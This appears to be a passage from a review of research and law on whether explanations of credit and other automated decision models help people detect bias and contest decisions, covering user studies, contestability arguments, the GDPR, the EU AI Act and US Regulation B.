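The researchers showed 206 participants how much each feature contributed to a prediction and showed the other 144 only the prediction. After participants had judged ten applicants, the researchers told everyone about bias in the model or in models like it, and told some of the university group which universities were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The table gives the statistically significant effects. Parity here is the share of women whom participants expected to repay, divided by the same share for men.

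| Comparison | Model used sex | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, compared with none | More people noticed unfairness, but parity got worse | No change in noticing, and parity got worse |
| Before and after disclosure, without explanations | No change | More people noticed unfairness if told about the universities; no change in parity |
| Before and after disclosure, with explanations | No significant change in noticing or parity | More people noticed unfairness, and parity improved |
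| Explanations and disclosure, compared with neither | More people noticed unfairness; no change in parity | More people noticed unfairness; no change in parity |

Explanations alone made participants less likely to predict that women would repay, even when the explanations helped them recognise that the model was biased. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations helped people rationalise the model's predictions instead of questioning them. One participant, after learning about the bias, wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

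Disclosure improved parity only for people who had explanations and a model that used university. For them, it did no more than offset the harm from the explanations, because people with both explanations and disclosure did not make significantly fairer decisions than people with neither. Every participant received some disclosure, so practice could also explain part of the improvement in the second round. But practice alone is an unlikely cause, because parity did not improve among people who had no explanations.

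Two other studies that Goyal and colleagues summarise also found that explanations can do harm. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) found that people thought a model less fair when its explanation highlighted protected features. People overrode the model more often when they rated it less fair, including in cases where overriding made the decisions less fair. In a study of bids for rental housing by Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), people who had seen explanations of a biased model made less fair decisions, and continued to do so after they lost access to the model.

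### A 2026 experiment on parole

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, but chance could account for most of it. They asked 48 US participants to grant or deny parole to people described in records based on the COMPAS data. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers balanced the recommendations so that they gave no useful information, and used random numbers to produce the charts.

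For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the gap in accuracy between decisions about black and white candidates. The average gap was smallest when participants saw the charts. But participants also made the most decisions in that condition, and gaps due to chance tend to shrink as the number of decisions grows. The last row of the table gives the average gap to expect from unbiased people who are right 60% of the time, about the participants' accuracy in every condition.

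| | Alone | With AI recommendation | With recommendation and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Reported gap in accuracy by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected by chance | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

The reported gaps are no larger than chance would produce, and they shrink at about the same rate. The researchers say that a simulation run before the experiment found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but the calculation above suggests there is one. An experiment with equal numbers of decisions in each condition would settle the question.

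Daish and colleagues also report that 63% of participants' denials were correct with the charts, compared with 45% when they decided alone. The 45% figure is hard to interpret because half the candidates reoffended, so anyone who is right 60% of the time overall must be right in more than half of their denials. Averaging over participants who made few or no denials may have distorted that figure.

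Many papers claim more for explanations than this evidence supports. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2024), Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues reviewed 175 articles and identified seven common claims about how explanations promote fairness. They found that these claims were often vague, based on an unstated standard of fairness, or beyond what explanation methods can do.

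### Whether an explanation shows that a decision was wrong

To challenge a loan denial, an applicant has to show that something is wrong with that particular decision. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that common explanations cannot show this. They call a decision correct if the lender would have made the same decision by applying its own threshold to the true probability of repayment for people with the applicant's features.

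They prove their point with an artificial model that has one feature, x, between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment equals x, and the lender wants to approve people whose probability is above 50%. Its model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2x otherwise. The table slightly extends this example and applies the model to four applicants.

| x | True probability | Model's estimate | Decision | Correct? |
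|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Deny | Yes |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Approve | No |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Approve | Yes |
| 0.80 | 80% | 40% | Deny | No |

Suppose the applicant with x = 0.20 receives the counterfactual explanation "You would have been approved with 0.26." The applicant might reasonably object that two such similar people should get the same decision. They should, so the model made a mistake about one of them. But the mistake was approving the person with 0.26, so the objection gives the lender no reason to reverse the denial.

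LIME has a similar limit. For the applicants with x = 0.60 and x = 0.80, it would fit the same line, 2 − 2x, which falls as x rises. Anyone who knows that repayment becomes more likely as x rises can tell from this line that the model is inaccurate near these applicants. But one of the two decisions is correct and the other is wrong, and identical explanations can't show which is which.

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a deep decision tree on German credit records. It rejected one applicant for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. Asking for a larger loan should not make approval more likely, so the model is probably wrong somewhere, but the applicant cannot tell whether the rejection was the mistake.

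### Evidence for reversing a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal:

- **Incorrect data.** The lender's file contains an error, and the model would approve the applicant with the correct value.
- **Missing evidence.** A fact that the model did not consider would change the decision, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.
- **Disagreement between models.** Other models that the lender had equally good grounds to choose would have approved the applicant.

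They prove a result about the last kind. Suppose the lender trains 100 equally well-supported models, and 70 would deny an applicant while 30 would approve. If denial is correct, 30 of the models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 70 are wrong. The chance that a model picked at random is wrong about this applicant is therefore at least 30%. This lower limit cannot exceed 50%, so on its own it cannot show that a denial is more likely to be wrong than right. It is better suited to identifying decisions that a person should review.

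None of this evidence is specifically about discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside. A decision can be correct by their definition and still be unfair, for example if past discrimination made the applicant more likely to default.

### What counterfactuals can support

A rejected applicant has grounds to complain of discrimination if the model would have approved the same file with a different race entered, even if its prediction was accurate. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) considers this and two other grounds for a challenge.

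The right counterfactual can be strong evidence of discrimination, but the applicant has to obtain it. As with Bob in the admissions example, the decision might reverse only when several protected features change together. With five yes-or-no protected features, there are 31 combinations of changes to try. A company that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can leave out the incriminating ones.

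Sometimes the applicant also needs outside evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a lawsuit over personality tests. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have got him an interview, but not that his disorder caused the low score or that the test was irrelevant to the job.

Suppose a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and that the prediction would change if he ate meat. The model may have learned that vegans often lack iron. If he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, he can argue that the pattern does not apply to him, but he needs to know a good deal of medicine to do so.

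A counterfactual explanation about an applicant's debt-to-income ratio might reveal that the bank recorded the wrong figure. But the bank might instead give one about something else, such as time in a job. Showing applicants their records is a more reliable way to find mistakes.

Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to submit a limited number of their own queries, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. The limit is needed because unlimited queries could reveal the model or other people's data. The proposal would be expensive, and they leave open how much cost is acceptable.

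Huang and Grote judge counterfactuals more favourably than Freiesleben and colleagues do, partly because they ask only whether the evidence is enough to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it is enough to reverse the decision. The applicant rejected for a loan of 1,344 has good reason to ask for a review, but not yet to demand the loan.

### Rights to an explanation in European law

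Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

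The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get from their personal data to the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because an explanation must be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

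Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues say these provisions arguably entitle people to test the model with other inputs and to learn whether equally good models give different results for their case. The judgment did not require companies to report such differences.

The new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, applies from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, Article 18 lets consumers ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. They can also give their own view and request a review of the decision. Article 6 separately forbids discrimination in the conditions for getting credit.

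Article 86 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, but only where other EU law does not already provide it. The Act as adopted in 2024 set the right's start date as 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal did not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, but it did list the rules that define a high-risk system, so a lender could argue that the right has no practical effect until those rules apply.

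### US credit law

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles rejected applicants to the specific principal reasons for a denial (12 CFR 1002.9). The lender must give the factors it actually considered, and cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. It need not explain how each factor counted against the applicant. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

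The commentary also allows lenders to choose the reasons in more than one way. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 5 for time in a job. If the lender compares these with the averages for all applicants, say 35 and 12, the shortfalls are 15 and 7, and income is the main reason. If it uses the averages for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, say 24 and 16, the shortfalls are 4 and 11, and time in the job is the main reason. The main reason therefore depends on the comparison, even though the scorecard is completely readable.

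The CFPB's April 2026 rule removed disparate-impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a lawsuit filed in October challenges the rule. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had already stopped examining them for disparate impact in July 2025. Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that this act allows disparate-impact claims.

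### Why the two duties need different evidence

A lender can meet its duty to explain decisions and still discriminate. Suppose the lender that approves only homeowners tells each rejected applicant, "You do not own a home." This reason is specific, accurate and complete, but it does not show that the lender approves the two groups at different rates, or that a fairer rule might work just as well. Conversely, a lender could prove that its approval rates are equal without giving anyone a reason for a denial.

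| Legal question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Why did the lender deny this applicant? | The applicant's file, and how the model used it |
| Did the lender treat people differently because of their group? | Files that differ only in the protected feature, the source of each input, and the lender's reasons for choosing the rule |
| Did a neutral rule have an unjustified effect on one group? | Approval rates by group, evidence of a business need, and results for alternative rules |

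Individual applicants rarely have evidence of an unjustified effect because they don't see the decisions on other people's applications. The lender may not have the necessary data either, because Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from asking about race or sex outside mortgage lending (12 CFR 1002.5). Someone then has to estimate group membership or collect it separately before calculating approval rates for each group.

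An explanation can still help start a discrimination case. Under the EU directives on racial equality (2000/43/EC) and on sex equality in goods and services (2004/113/EC), a claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The defendant must then prove that there was none. A counterfactual showing that the decision would change if only the applicant's sex were different could be such a fact. An explanation that mentions only home ownership would probably need supporting statistics.

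### The legal case for interpretable models

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that the law should not rely on post-hoc explanations. They make three objections. Different explanations can fit the same decision, so an applicant who follows the advice in one cannot be sure it will work. An explanation may not give the actual reasons for the decision, because a separate method produces it afterward. Without those reasons, nobody can properly judge whether the decision deserves blame.

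The actual reasons for a decision matter especially in law. Babic and Cohen cite *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), in which the US Supreme Court held that courts may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. Regulation B similarly requires lenders to give the factors they actually considered. A lender that uses a surrogate model to generate its reasons might name a factor that played no part in the decision.

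Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models. They accept that such models are sometimes less accurate, particularly in medicine, and say lawmakers should face this trade-off openly. For credit decisions, the loss of accuracy may be small, since additive models are often nearly as accurate as opaque ones on tabular data.

Huang and Grote's work suggests a partial reply, which is that people can sometimes challenge a decision without knowing the model's internal reasons. A test showing that the model would have approved the applicant if their race were different is enough to justify a review. Even with an interpretable model, the owner may still be able to choose which reasons to report, as the scorecard example shows, and the applicant's file may still contain mistakes.

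Babic and Cohen have the stronger argument when the law requires a lender to give reasons for a denial, because the lender can calculate those reasons from a readable scorecard without relying on an approximation. Their argument does not extend to disparate impact, which a court cannot assess from the model alone.
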